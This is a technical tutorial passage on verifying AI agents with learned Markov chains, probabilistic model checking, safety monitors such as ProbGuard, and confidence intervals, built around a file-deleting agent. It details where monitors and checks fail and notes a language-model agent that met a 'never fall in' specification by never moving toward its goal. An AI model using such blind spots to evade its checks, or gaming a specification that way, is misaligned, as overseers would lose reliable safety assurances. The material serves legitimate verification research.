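TriCEGAR, the successor to AgentGuard, records a set of variables at each tool call, such as the number of steps so far or whether the tests passed. It then learns a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about these variables, and each end point of the tree becomes a state. According to *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), the learning algorithm always picks the question that most reduces the uncertainty about which tool the agent will call next.

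Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. Suppose that in 100 recorded situations the agent next called `read` 50 times and `delete` 50 times, which is an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose also that it had already checked for a backup in half of these situations, and that it called `delete` in 45 of those 50 but in only 5 of the others. The entropy within each half is then 0.47 bits. Asking whether the agent had checked therefore reduces the entropy by 0.53 bits, and the tree would probably include this question.

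Koohestani and colleagues train the tree to predict the next tool call because every log contains it and nobody has to label it. This target works poorly when the danger does not depend on the choice of tool. If the agent deletes project files and scratch files in the same way, knowing which kind it is about to delete does not help predict the next call, so the tree puts both in one state. Their appendix mentions another target, whether the run eventually violates the specification. That would separate the two kinds of file, but only if the log contains enough violations to learn from. TriCEGAR replaces the handwritten rules, but developers still have to choose which variables to record.

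**Categories from a language model.** *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to label the steps of recorded runs. The language model first receives the steps of all runs together and proposes categories for the agent's actions and their outcomes. In a second pass, it merges categories that mean the same thing. It then labels every step with one action category and one outcome category. Alergia, a state-merging algorithm, builds the Markov chain from these labels.

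ATLAS handles free text without hand-made features or chosen variables. TraceToChain can too if a pretrained sentence encoder, which turns text into numbers, supplies its features, but its published tests did not use this option. ATLAS also introduces labelling errors, which matter most for rare events. Suppose the agent skips the backup check in 0.1% of deletions, and the language model wrongly labels 1% of the checked deletions as unchecked. The measured rate of skipped checks is then about 1.1%, and the computed probability of harm is 0.27% instead of 0.025%. A person can remove such false alarms by rereading the few steps labelled as harmful, but this does not find missed cases.

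The choice of method matters a lot for the file-deleting agent, because its specification distinguishes checked from unchecked deletions and only one of the four methods is certain to preserve that distinction.

| Method | What people supply | Checked and unchecked deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates (Wang and Wei) | specification and domain rules | separate, because the specification depends on the check |
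| Clusters (*Measuring the Unmeasurable*) | features of each step | together, unless a feature records the check |
| Decision tree (Koohestani and colleagues) | variables to record | separate if the check helps to predict the next tool call |
| Language-model categories (Lopez-Miguel and colleagues) | the logs | separate if the categories differ or the runs continue differently |

### How Alergia merges states

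In the other three methods, steps with the same description always share a state. Alergia can give them different states if the runs continue differently afterwards. It works on sequences of labels and proceeds as follows:

1. It arranges the runs in a tree. Each node represents a beginning that one or more runs share, and stores the number of runs that passed through it. The runs "working, working, finished" and "working, deleting, working" share their first node and then separate.
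2. It compares two nodes with the same label. They are compatible if the runs continued from both in similar proportions, and if the same is true of the nodes below them.
3. It merges compatible nodes, adds up their counts, and merges the branches below them as well. Merging a node with one of its own ancestors creates a loop.
4. It repeats the comparison until no compatible nodes remain, and then divides the counts to get probabilities.

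For the file-deleting agent, the tree begins with a long row of "working" nodes, one for each number of steps since the start. At nearly all of these nodes, about 8% of the runs that get there finish next and 2% go on to a deletion. So Alergia merges the nodes into a single state with a loop, which recovers the original chain.

How similar the proportions have to be depends on the amount of data. Suppose *n*₁ runs passed through one node and *n*₂ through the other, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ of them continued with a certain label. In the original version of the test, the nodes are compatible on that label if

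|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

where α is a small number that the modeller chooses. For α = 0.05 the square root is about 1.36. The variant in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016), called AALERGIA, has a parameter ε instead, and a larger ε leads to more merging and fewer states.

Now suppose the agent deletes a file with probability 30% if it has just deleted another, and 2% otherwise. A chain with only one "working" state cannot represent this. Alergia can learn separate states for ordinary work and for the step after a deletion, but only if the log is long enough. With 1,000 visits to the ordinary state and 19 to the other, its test allows the deletion frequencies to differ by up to 0.35. The actual difference is 0.28, so Alergia merges the two states, and the learned model no longer shows that one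 deletion makes another more likely. Keeping the states separate would take 33 visits to the state after a deletion.

Given enough runs, AALERGIA provably converges to the true model if a Markov chain can represent the system, the runs are independent, and the length of a run does not depend on the states it visits. Runs are not independent if the agent carries notes from one to the next. If the agent stops as soon as the task is done, the length of a run depends on the states it visits, but the modeller can get around this by treating "finished" as a state that repeats forever.

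Lopez-Miguel and colleagues argue that ATLAS can therefore infer hidden states of the agent's decision-making, and that its labels do not need to satisfy the Markov property by themselves. The argument is right in principle, but they learned each chain from only 20 runs. If the runs split evenly between two nodes, each node has ten visits, and the test with α = 0.05 merges them unless the proportions differ by more than 0.86. With so few runs, most states in a learned chain probably come from the labels rather than from differences in later behaviour.

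### Transitions that never occurred

In the 81 runs, the agent never went straight from "working" to "harmed". A log cannot show whether such a transition is impossible or just rare, and the designers of these systems disagree about how to handle this.

TriCEGAR leaves unseen transitions out of the model, so any run that contains one has probability 0. Koohestani and colleagues want the model to contain only observed behaviour because they also use it to detect unusual runs.

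Leaving out transitions that never appear in the log can be dangerous when the model is used to judge safety. Suppose the log contains 300 deletions, all of them after a check, and the rates of finishing and deleting are as before. The estimated probability of skipping the check is 0, so the chain gives a probability of harm of 0. The usual remedy is add-one (Laplace) smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation to each possible outcome. The estimate for a skipped check becomes 1/302 and the probability of harm 0.083%, or about one run in 1,200. Since 300 deletions take about 1,200 runs, the smoothed model in effect assumes that the next run could be the first harmful one.

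With little data, the imaginary observations largely determine the estimate. After *n* deletions without a skipped check, add-one smoothing gives a probability of harm of 1/(4*n* + 9). Thirty runs contain about seven deletions, so the estimate is 2.7% and the specification fails. If the agent never skips a check, the specification holds from the eleventh deletion on, so the verdict at this stage depends only on the length of the log.

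ProbGuard and TraceToChain both add one to the counts but differ in where they add it. Wang and Wei smooth only the transitions that the domain rules allow. If state *i* has *kᵢ* allowed successors, the estimate for moving from *i* to *j* is

(nᵢⱼ + 1)/(nᵢ + kᵢ)

where *nᵢⱼ* counts the moves from *i* to *j* and *nᵢ* counts all moves out of *i*. A transition that the rules forbid keeps probability 0. For example, a car that has crashed cannot go on to reach its destination.

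TraceToChain has no such rules and smooths every transition, including the direct exits to success and failure. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* justifies this by arguing that a rarely visited state should not rule out plausible exits that have not occurred. With *m* clusters, the denominator is *nᵢ* + *m* + 2. With six clusters and ten logged visits to a state, each unseen exit has probability 1/18, or 5.6%. Even if all ten visits led to the same next state, the seven other exits have a combined probability of 39%, including 5.6% for immediate failure.

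The log of the 81 runs gives three different answers under the three rules:

| Rule for unseen transitions | Skipped check | Straight from working to harm | Probability of harm | Limit of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave out | 1/20 | 0 | 1.23% | holds |
| add one where allowed | 2/22 | 0 | 2.30% | fails |
| add one everywhere | 2/24 | 1/1,004 | 3.34% | fails |

In the last row, the imaginary step straight from "working" to "harmed" has a small probability, but it adds 1.2 percentage points to the result because a run has about 12 working steps.

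Restricting the smoothing to allowed transitions seems the best of the three rules for a safety check, because a person can review the list of what is allowed. If the list wrongly omits a transition, the false zero returns, and no smoothing rule helps with an event the model has no state for, such as overwriting a file. The result also depends on the size of the imaginary observation. Adding 0.1 instead of 1 to the allowed transitions gives 1.35%, and the specification holds again. If the verdict changes with the smoothing rule, the log is too short to settle it, and the modeller should say so rather than pick the rule that gives the more convenient answer.

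Wang and Wei dropped smoothing for their own driving tests. In the Markov chains for those tests, the car stays in the same state in more than 99.9% of steps, and other transitions have probabilities below 0.00001. Bounding the error with smoothing would have required an impractically long log, so they used the plain frequencies.

### How the learned models performed

Wang and Wei built ProbGuard to monitor an agent while it runs. It looks up the probability that the run will stay safe from the current state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. They tested it on the driving system Apollo in seven simulated scenarios that lead to traffic violations or collisions. Apollo combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. Wang and Wei learned each chain from 30 runs, fewer than their analysis requires for a formal guarantee.

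The monitor raised an alarm before the violation in all seven scenarios. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms on safe runs and gave warnings 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. The false-alarm rate on safe runs rose to 75% at a threshold of 50% and to 100% at 70%, the threshold that gave the longest warning, 38.66 seconds. Wang and Wei attribute the false alarms mainly to the strictness of the high thresholds and partly to estimation error. Their choice of runs may also have contributed. They learned the chains from scenarios known to produce violations, so the counts probably overstate the risk of ordinary driving.

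The household tests used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, again with 30 runs per task. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt so it could reconsider.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stops the agent below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stops the agent below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warns the agent below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

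A monitor that stopped runs at random would reduce both columns by roughly the same factor. Stopping below 90% left only 6% of the unsafe runs but 18% of the completed tasks, so the learned chain contains information about which runs are in danger. The test is weaker evidence that the chain's probabilities are accurate. A monitor works well if it ranks dangerous states above safe ones, even if every probability is too high, but checking a 2% limit requires accurate probabilities.

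*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests accuracy more directly. The researchers split each of seven sets of 400 runs in half, used TraceToChain to learn a chain from one half, and compared the chain's predictions with the other half. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053, and the median of the seven sets' largest errors was 0.048. Much of this error may be sampling noise, because a share of 50% measured on 200 runs has a standard error of 0.035.

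However, the test was easy because the researchers generated all the runs from Markov chains, which they modelled on public summaries of agent failures. They then added noise and cut about 5% of the runs short. The test therefore shows only that the pipeline can recover a Markov chain from data that a Markov chain produced. The paper states this limit and leaves raw runs from agent benchmarks to future work because they lack the necessary features for each step. An error of 0.053 would also be too large for the file-deleting agent, whose total risk is 0.0123.

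TriCEGAR has the least evidence so far. Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 runs of random file operations as a baseline and 1,000 test runs with planted anomalies, such as extremely long runs or an unusual ratio of reads to writes. The system multiplies the probabilities of all the transitions in a run and raises an alarm if the product is unusually low. The paper reports, without giving rates, that the system detected both kinds of anomaly but raised many false alarms for the ratios.

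Koohestani and colleagues suspect that some states cover too many different situations. Their intended solution is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which gives TriCEGAR its name. When the checker finds a violation, the system would look for recorded runs that contain the same steps. If there are none, it would split the state responsible and check again. They describe this loop in detail but have not built it, so the current version stops after the first decision tree. The scoring may also cause some of the trouble. It uses the probability of each outcome given the tool and ignores how likely the agent was to choose that tool, so an odd mix of reads and writes affects the score only indirectly.

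For ATLAS, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recorded 20 runs of at most 20 turns on each of 12 test machines and learned a separate chain for each machine. The same language model drove the agent and labelled its steps. They used the chains to explain the agent's strategies and to guide smaller language models. These uses need a chain that gets the main patterns right, but they don't test whether a probability of 1% or 2% is correct.

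### Tool choices as open choices

The other three systems learn Markov chains, while TriCEGAR learns an MDP. Its actions are the tools, and the log provides the probabilities of what happens next for each state and tool. The MDP leaves open which tool the agent calls, although the log also shows how often the agent called each one. Koohestani and colleagues leave this open because they are uncertain how the agent will choose tools once it is in use. This has some merit, since a new prompt can quickly change which tools an agent prefers, while a tool's failure rate may stay the same.

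They then have the checker compute the maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure, and suggest a warning when the minimum probability of failure exceeds a threshold. They call these bounds conservative indicators of risk. But the minimum probability of failure is an optimistic bound, because it assumes the agent always picks the best possible tool.

In the file-deleting example, the tools are `read`, `delete` and `finish`. The scheduler can call `finish` at once, so the minimum probability of harm is 0, both for the agent in the log, whose actual risk is 1.23%, and for an agent that never checks for backups, whose risk is 20%. A low minimum therefore does not show that an agent is safe. A high minimum means that failure is likely whatever the agent does, but it can appear too late to help. For example, if exceeding a step limit counts as failure, an agent with one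 step left and two steps of work to do has a minimum of 100%, and by then the failure cannot be prevented.

The maximum probability of failure, the conservative figure, is 100% here, as in the hand-written model with open choices. Neither the minimum nor the maximum reflects the agent's preferences in the log. If the modeller sets each tool's probability to its recorded frequency, the probability of failure is again 1.23%.

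Learning an MDP from runs makes more sense when someone outside the system makes the choices that the model leaves open. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012) introduces IOALERGIA, a version of Alergia for sequences of alternating inputs and outputs. The paper tests it on a slot machine, where the player chooses the inputs and the machine determines the outputs. It compares the learned model's maximum and minimum probabilities of winning a given number of coins with those of the model that generated the data. The maximum is useful to a player, who can follow the scheduler that attains it. An operator studying an agent's log has no such control over the agent's choice of tools.

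## Modelling only the environment and querying the agent itself

A modeller who can run the agent does not need to describe its decision rule. They model only the environment, as an MDP, query the agent for its action in each state it can reach, and check the resulting Markov chain.

Querying the agent can cover situations that never came up in its logs. Suppose the backup service is down at one working step in 10,000. A log of 1,000 working steps has only about a 10% chance of containing such a step, so a model learned from the log probably contains no information about what the agent does during an outage. If the environment model has a state for the outage, the modeller can query the agent there as easily as anywhere else. The method also works for a neural network of any size or design, because it uses only the network's answers and doesn't analyze its weights.

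### Building the chain one query at a time

For the file-deleting agent, the environment consists of the folder and the tools that act on it:

```
mdp

module files
  checked : bool init false;
  lost    : bool init false;
  done    : bool init false;

  [read]   !done & !lost -> true;
  [check]  !done & !lost -> (checked'=true);
  [delete] !done & !lost & checked  -> (checked'=false);
  [delete] !done & !lost & !checked -> (lost'=true);
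  [finish] !done & !lost -> (done'=true);
  [stop]   done | lost -> true;
endmodule

label "harm" = lost;
```

The agent has no module. Its four tools are open choices, so the maximum probability of harm is 100%, as in the hand-written model with open choices. The queries then replace each open choice with what the agent actually does. COOL-MC, which Gross and colleagues published in 2022 for trained neural networks, does this while Storm is building the model:

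1. Put the start state on a list of states to visit.
2. Take a state from the list and ask the agent for its action there.
3. Look up in the MDP where that action can lead and with what probabilities. Add these transitions to the chain, and put every state that is new on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.
5. Pass the finished chain to Storm together with the specification.

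Suppose we query the agent in the start state and find that it reads with probability 0.90, finishes with 0.08, checks for a backup with 0.019 and deletes without checking with 0.001. These match the earlier numbers, since 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 and 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The chain gains three states: checked, finished and harmed. In the checked state the agent always deletes, which leads back to the start. The finished and harmed states offer no choice, so two queries are enough to build the chain. Storm then computes the probability of harm as 0.001/0.081, or 1.23%.

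The construction assumes that every open choice in the MDP belongs to the agent. If the environment also contains an attacker, the builder has to keep all the attacker's choices and query the agent only for the agent's own, so the result is an MDP instead of a Markov chain.

### Why the chain is smaller than the full model

The folder's full MDP has five reachable states, but the chain has only four. The chain lacks the state where the agent has finished right after a check. This agent always deletes after a check, so the builder never reaches that state.

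In larger models, the difference in size can determine whether the check is possible. In COOL-MC's taxi environment, where the agent must transport passengers without running out of fuel, the MDP has 8,576 states and the Markov chain induced by one trained network has 252. The chain also needs fewer transitions per state, because the builder stores the outcomes of only the chosen action.

The saving is smaller where chance determines most of what happens. In another of the 2022 environments, an agent avoids two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The MDP has 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The chain still has a million states, presumably because the obstacles' random movement makes almost every arrangement possible whatever the agent does, but it has only 29 million transitions, which Storm could handle. On a 12 × 12 grid,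 even the chain was too large.

However, the result applies to only one agent. The operator can check further specifications on the same chain, but has to build a new chain for each new version of the agent.

### Turning a state into a prompt

A trained network takes the state's variables as numbers, but a language model needs text. In 2025, Gross and colleagues therefore added two functions to the construction. An encoder turns the state into a prompt, and a parser turns the language model's answer into an action. With *I* for the encoder, *f* for the language model and *O* for the parser, the agent's action in state *s* is

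π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

The model checker verifies this whole combination, including the prompt. In the Frozen Lake environment, an agent must cross a 4 × 4 grid of ice to a frisbee without falling into one of four holes. The prompt lists the holes, explains that a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.33 and otherwise sideways, gives the current square and asks for the name of one action. Removing the list of holes from the prompt would produce a different agent, with a different Markov chain and probably a different result.

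The encoder also determines which states the language model can tell apart. The taxi's state includes the passenger's location and destination, but the prompt contains only the taxi's coordinates and fuel, so two states that differ only in where the passenger is waiting produce the same prompt. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* formalizes this step as an observation function between the state and the agent. In that paper, the model's states are identification numbers, and the treatment rule receives 47 clinical measurements for each.

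Even the choice between near-synonyms in a prompt can affect the result. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, computed how likely language models were to continue a sentence about a winning player with male terms. The probability changed considerably when they replaced "player" with "athlete" or "contestant". It is therefore better to build the chain with several wordings of the prompt and report the spread of results.

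For the file-deleting agent, the encoder has to invent details for the prompt, because the real agent sees file names, a task description and error messages, while the model has only three Boolean variables. If the modeller always writes `old.csv` into the prompt, the result applies only to an agent that always sees that file name. COOL-MC's feature abstraction suggests a way to cover more names. For a variable that the agent should ignore, such as the taxi's exact fuel level, the tool queries the network at every value in a range and keeps all the resulting actions as nondeterministic choices. The modeller could do the same with 20 file names, and the checker would then return the best and worst cases over those names only.

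Parsing also introduces assumptions. If the 2025 tool cannot parse an answer, it either uses a default action or raises an error. If the chosen action is unavailable in the current state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, according to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026).

In the folder model that action is `check`. Suppose 2% of the agent's answers in the start state are unusable, and this rule replaces them with `check` when they would all otherwise have been `read`. The probability of harm stays at 1.23%, because extra checks do no harm. But if the tool for checking backups were called `verify`, the first action alphabetically would be `delete`, and the probability of harm would rise to 0.021/0.101, or 20.8%. The modeller should instead copy what the agent's real software does with an unusable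 answer, which may be to ask again.

### How small language models scored

Gross and colleagues tested five language models that run on a local machine, with 1.5 billion to about 7 billion parameters. They used three environments, each with one specification. A taxi should not run out of fuel, an agent on ice should not fall into the water, and a trader on a simplified stock market should not lose all its money and stocks. The baseline in each environment was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The table gives the probability of the bad event, the number of states in the chain, and the time taken to build and check it.

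| Agent | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: in the water | Stock market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6 states, 34 s) | 0.98 (17 states, 15,276 s) | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11 states, 13 s) | 0.97 (17 states, 13 s) | 0.15 (691 states, 678 s) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11 states, 7 s) | 0.96 (17 states, 3 s) | 0 (48 states, 10 s) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11 states, 21 s) | 0.96 (17 states, 14 s) | 0 (94 states, 133 s) |
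| Mistral 7B | 1 (11 states, 5 s) | 0 (4 states, 0.5 s) | 0 (48 states, 8 s) |
| trained network | 0 (252 states, 5 s) | 0.18 (14 states, under 1 s) | 0 (130 states, under 1 s) |

Gross and colleagues conclude that the language models generally did worse than the trained networks. On the ice grid, four of the language models did hardly better than chance. An agent moving at random there falls into the water with probability 0.986, which can be calculated by solving one equation per square.

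Mistral's score of 0 on Frozen Lake is the best in the column, ahead of the trained network's, but its agent never gets the frisbee. Its chain has only four squares and ten transitions, and none of the squares is a hole. The only policy that produces this chain is to answer "up" on every square of the top row, which makes the agent slide back and forth along the upper edge forever. This satisfies the specification, which only required the agent to avoid falling in. The zeros for the stock market may have a similar cause, because a trader who never buys anything cannot go bankrupt. Checking a second specification on the same chain, such as the probability of reaching the goal, would settle this with almost no extra computation.

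The taxi results are the weakest evidence. The prompt asked the language models only to reach a gas station, while the network had also learned to deliver passengers. DeepSeek's chain has six states, and two of its answers were unusable, so the tool's default action probably contributed to its result of zero.

All five models are small, and their scores don't show what larger ones can do. In 2026, Gross and Spieker tested language models' answers about seven environments of this kind. A reasoning model passed 85% of the test cases and a mid-size model passed 70%, while one with a billion parameters did worse than random guessing. They caution that a language model that names the best action in single states may still fail to reach the goal when it has to act through a whole run.

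### Agents that sample their answers

A language model normally draws its answer at random, so the same prompt can produce different actions. In 2025, Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that each prompt always returns the same answer. For the file-deleting agent, this would give a probability of harm of either 0% or 100%, rather than 1.23%. With about 90% of seeds, the agent answers `read` in the start state and reads forever, while with one seed in 1,000 it answers `delete` and harm is certain.

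COOL-MC's original treatment of such agents, keeping only the likeliest action in each state, has the same defect. The likeliest action in the start state is `read`, so the computed probability of harm would be 0. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, replaced this shortcut with the full distribution. The builder follows every action that the agent takes with a probability above zero, and the chance of moving from state *s* to state *s′* becomes

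P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) × T(s, a, s′)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent picks action *a* and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to *s′*. In their example, the agent goes up with probability 0.3, and going up leads from position A to position B with probability 0.2, which makes 0.06 for the step from A to B.

In one test, a climbing game in which the player has to dodge falling objects, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0 and the full distribution gave 1. The two results agreed to the reported precision in three other tests, so a modeller cannot tell from the shortcut's answer whether it is safe to use. Using the full distribution increased the climbing chain from 8,192 to 40,960 states, and the time to build and check it from 146 to 1,313 seconds.

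With a language model, the distribution is harder to obtain. If the answer is a single token (a word or part of a word), the modeller can read its probability from the model's output, provided the software gives access to it. Ollama, the program that ran the models in 2025, did not. Otherwise the modeller has to send the same prompt many times and count the answers. An unchecked deletion has probability 0.001 in the start state, and 1,000 queries would miss it 37% of the time. Querying that state 1,000 times gives the same information as the 1,000 working steps in the log, so sampling brings back the problem of rare events, although it lets the modeller choose which states to query.

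### What the queries cost

Querying a trained network is fast, and COOL-MC needed about 3 milliseconds per state to build the million-state chain for the obstacle grid. Llama 3.2 took about one second per state on the stock market, so a million states would take more than 11 days. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took about 15 minutes per state on Frozen Lake. Sampling each prompt 1,000 times multiplies these times by 1,000. When several states produce the same prompt, caching lets them share one distribution.

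In Gross's 2026 paper, a language model writes the weights of a small neural network, which then acts in its place, so the builder queries only the small network. With two language models and three environments, the network reached the best possible probability in all 18 runs. A check of the whole chain is still necessary. In one further run, with a requirement about fuel reserves, a round of corrections raised the share of states in which the network chose an optimal action to 98.4% but made the network violate the requirement. The language model repaired this only after it was given the checker's result. This method works only if the operator is willing to deploy the small network. An agent that has to read documents and error messages still needs the language model itself.

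Even when queries take little compute, the agent's action must depend only on the current state. This excludes an agent that rereads its own transcript, unless the state includes everything in the transcript that affects its actions. Someone must also still write an abstract model of the environment. Frozen Lake is a game with known rules, but the environment model in the sepsis study consists of probabilities estimated from about 17,000 patient records. If those probabilities are wrong, exact answers from the real agent do not correct them.

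### Chains of tokens

Bounded PCTL checking, the method of the 2025 study on sentences about players, models a language model's writing as a Markov chain, with no environment. A state is the text so far, and a transition adds one token with the probability that the language model assigns to it. PCTL is the logic that PRISM and Storm users write specifications in, such as `P<=0.02 [ F "harm" ]`. To apply PCTL to text, the user supplies a function that assigns a number to each text, such as a count of male and female terms, and the specification refers to that number.

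Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, so the full chain is far too large. Gross and colleagues therefore keep only the most likely tokens from each state, stopping when their probabilities add up to a threshold α or when they have *k* tokens, and they end the chain after *L* steps. The remaining probability goes to a terminal state that represents all omitted continuations. The chains still grow quickly. For five tokens after "The player won because", with α = 0.8 and *k* = 15, Mistral 7B produced 255,085 states, and building and checking the chain took more than 13 hours. The probability of male terms was 3.65%, against 0.30% for female terms.

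These figures are exact for the truncated chain, but they are only lower bounds for the real language model, as long as the terminal state does not count as a hit. Some of the discarded continuations would also contain male terms. With α = 0.8, the chain is guaranteed to keep only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the probability over five tokens, and less if the limit *k* takes effect first. The real probability could therefore be much higher than 3.65%. In one comparison, using Gemma 2B and two tokens, raising *k* from 9 to 32,000 at α = 0.9 changed the result from 0.004 to 0.005 and increased the chain from 499 to 9,637 states.

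Truncation is awkward for safety analysis because it discards the unlikely tokens, which may include the harmful ones. Suppose α = 0.98 for the file-deleting agent's four answers in the start state. The chain keeps `read` and `finish`, and the computed probability of harm is 0. But the discarded 0.02 per step adds up, so 20% of all runs end in the terminal state, and the chain does not model what happens in them. The probability of harm could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

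*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes such a range for the text that a language model writes in response to a single prompt. The program keeps a tree of partial answers, always extends the most likely unfinished one, and classifies each complete answer as acceptable or not. The lower bound on the probability of an acceptable answer is the total probability of the answers confirmed as acceptable, and the upper bound adds the probability of all unfinished answers. The range is valid whenever the user stops the program.

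For the file-deleting agent, keeping the upper bound on harm can be enough to show that the agent meets the 2% limit. With α = 0.999, the chain includes `read`, `finish` and `check`, and leaves out only the unchecked deletion. The lower bound is still 0, but only 1.23% of runs now end in the terminal state, so at most 1.23% can be harmful.

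## Unknown probabilities as ranges, and how much data narrows them

Every method so far, whether guessing, counting in a log or sampling with repeated queries, gives a single number for how often the agent skips the backup check. In the log of 81 runs, the agent skipped the check for 1 of 20 deletions, so the modeller wrote 0.05. But an agent with a true rate of 1% or 20% could also have produced this log. At 1%, the agent would skip at least one check in 20 about 18% of the time, and at 20% it would skip no more than one about 7% of the time. The probability of harm is 0.25% for the first agent and 4.8% for the second. A model that contains only the 0.05 gives 1.23%, whether the modeller saw 20 deletions or 20,000.

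### What one skip in 20 deletions establishes

A confidence interval replaces the single estimate with a range of rates compatible with the data. For counts, the Clopper-Pearson method computes such a range exactly. If the agent skips 1 of 20 checks, the 95% interval runs from 0.13% to 24.9%. At a skip rate of 0.13%, the agent would have only a 2.5% probability of skipping one or more of 20 checks. At 24.9%, it would have the same probability of skipping one or none.

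The probability of harm is 0.03% with one of these rates in the chain and 5.9% with the other. The 2% limit lies between them, so the log is not enough to tell whether the agent meets the specification. The earlier conclusion that it does relied on taking the 1.23% estimate as the true value.

The method assumes that the deletions are independent. If an agent that skips one check in a run tends to skip the next one too, 20 deletions from five runs contain less information than 20 from separate runs, so the interval should be wider than the method calculates.

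The pipeline in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* therefore offers two kinds of interval for each transition. The first comes from the smoothed counts, which include one imaginary observation for every possible exit. For 1 skip in 20 and four possible exits, it runs from 1.1% to 22%, and the imaginary skip raises its centre above the observed 5%. The second comes from a bootstrap, which draws whole runs at random from the log, with repetition, until it has a new log of the same length. It then re-estimates the probabilities and repeats the process many times. Because it draws whole runs, the spread of the results reflects any dependence within a run.

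The bootstrap handles rare events badly, though. With one harmful run in 81, about 37% of the redrawn logs contain no harmful run. If the original log contains no harmful run, no redrawn log does either, and an interval based on plain frequencies contains only 0. Smoothing prevents this, but the result then depends again on the imaginary observations.

In the paper's seven sets of simulated runs, the median 95% interval for a transition between intermediate states was about 0.11 wide with the first method and between 0.08 and 0.10 with the bootstrap. The widest was 0.34. These intervals are narrow enough to show which step usually follows which, but far too wide to check a 2% limit.

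### Leaving the skip rate as a symbol

The modeller can work out how the risk depends on the skip rate first and bring in the data later. A parametric model has symbols in place of some of its probabilities, and the checker returns a formula instead of a number. Let *s* be the skip rate (the constant `p_skip` in the PRISM file, not the variable `s`). The checker finds the formula by eliminating one state after another:

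1. Without the state "deleting", the agent moves from "working" straight to "harmed" with probability 0.02*s* and stays in "working" with probability 0.90 + 0.02(1 − *s*).
2. The agent therefore leaves "working" with probability 0.08 + 0.02*s* per step, and the share of these exits that lead to harm is the probability of ever reaching harm.

P(harm) = 0.02s / (0.08 + 0.02s)

At *s* = 5% this gives the earlier 1.23%, and it reaches 2% at *s* = 8.2%. Whether the specification holds now depends on one measurable rate.

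To get this formula from PRISM, the modeller deletes the value of `p_skip` from the file, so that the line reads `const double p_skip;`, and names the constant on the command line:

```
prism agent.prism agent.props -prop 2 -param p_skip=0:1
```

According to PRISM's *Parametric Model Checking*, the tool computes the fraction without rounding errors. The symbols may appear only in probabilities, not in guards or updates. This mode does not support specifications with a step limit, such as `F<=20`.

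Leaving the finishing rate *f* and the deletion rate *d* as symbols too gives *ds*/(*f* + *ds*). This expression doesn't contain the probability of continuing to work, so the agent's speed doesn't affect it. The specification holds as long as *ds*/*f* is at most 1/49, or no more than one unchecked deletion for every 49 finished tasks.

PRISM can also report for which regions of the symbols' values a specification is true. It checks each region only approximately, at its corners and at five random points by default. This is safe for the file-deleting agent because its risk only rises with the skip rate. If a risk peaked inside a region, the check could miss the peak.

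Storm has a separate program for parametric models, `storm-pars`, with one mode for proving that a specification holds for all parameter values in a region. Another mode searches for a single value that satisfies the specification, which is useful when the operator can set the parameter. For example, if the operator adds a filter that catches a share *c* of the unchecked deletions, the agent meets the 2% limit once *c* is above about 67%, even with a skip rate of 24.9%.

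### How many deletions settle the question

The modeller can use the formula to calculate how much data is needed to reach the verdict. The table assumes that the rates of finishing and deleting are known. A run contains about 0.25 deletions on average.

| Skipped checks | Runs, about | 95% interval for the skip rate | Probability of harm | Limit of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 80 | 0.13% to 24.9% | 0.03% to 5.9% | undecided |
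| 5 in 20 | 80 | 8.7% to 49.1% | 2.1% to 10.9% | fails |
| 0 in 44 | 180 | 0% to 8.0% | 0% to 1.97% | holds |
| 5 in 100 | 400 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 0.4% to 2.7% | undecided |
| 15 in 300 | 1,200 | 2.8% to 8.1% | 0.7% to 1.99% | holds |

If an agent skips 5% of its checks, the operator needs to observe about 300 deletions, or 1,200 runs, before the upper end of the interval falls below 8.2%. That requires the agent to skip at most 15 of the 300 checks, which happens only 57% of the time. For a 90% chance, the operator needs roughly 700 deletions.

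An agent that never skips a check gets its verdict sooner, after 44 deletions. Add-one smoothing led to a safe verdict for the same agent after 11 deletions, which was too early by this standard.

Deletions are rare in ordinary runs, so it takes much less work to produce them on purpose in a copy of the file system. The test deletions have to resemble real ones, including in their file names and the length of the session. A skip rate measured on fresh sessions with one obvious file may be lower than the rate late in a long session.

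### Ranges in the model

A formula becomes unwieldy once a model has dozens of unknown rates. The alternative is to put the ranges into the model. An interval model gives each transition a lower and an upper limit, and it represents every chain whose probabilities lie within these limits and add up to 1 in each state. Interval models belong to a larger class called robust MDPs. Suilen and colleagues define these as MDPs with a set of possible transition probabilities, from which an adversary, usually called nature, picks those worst for the agent.

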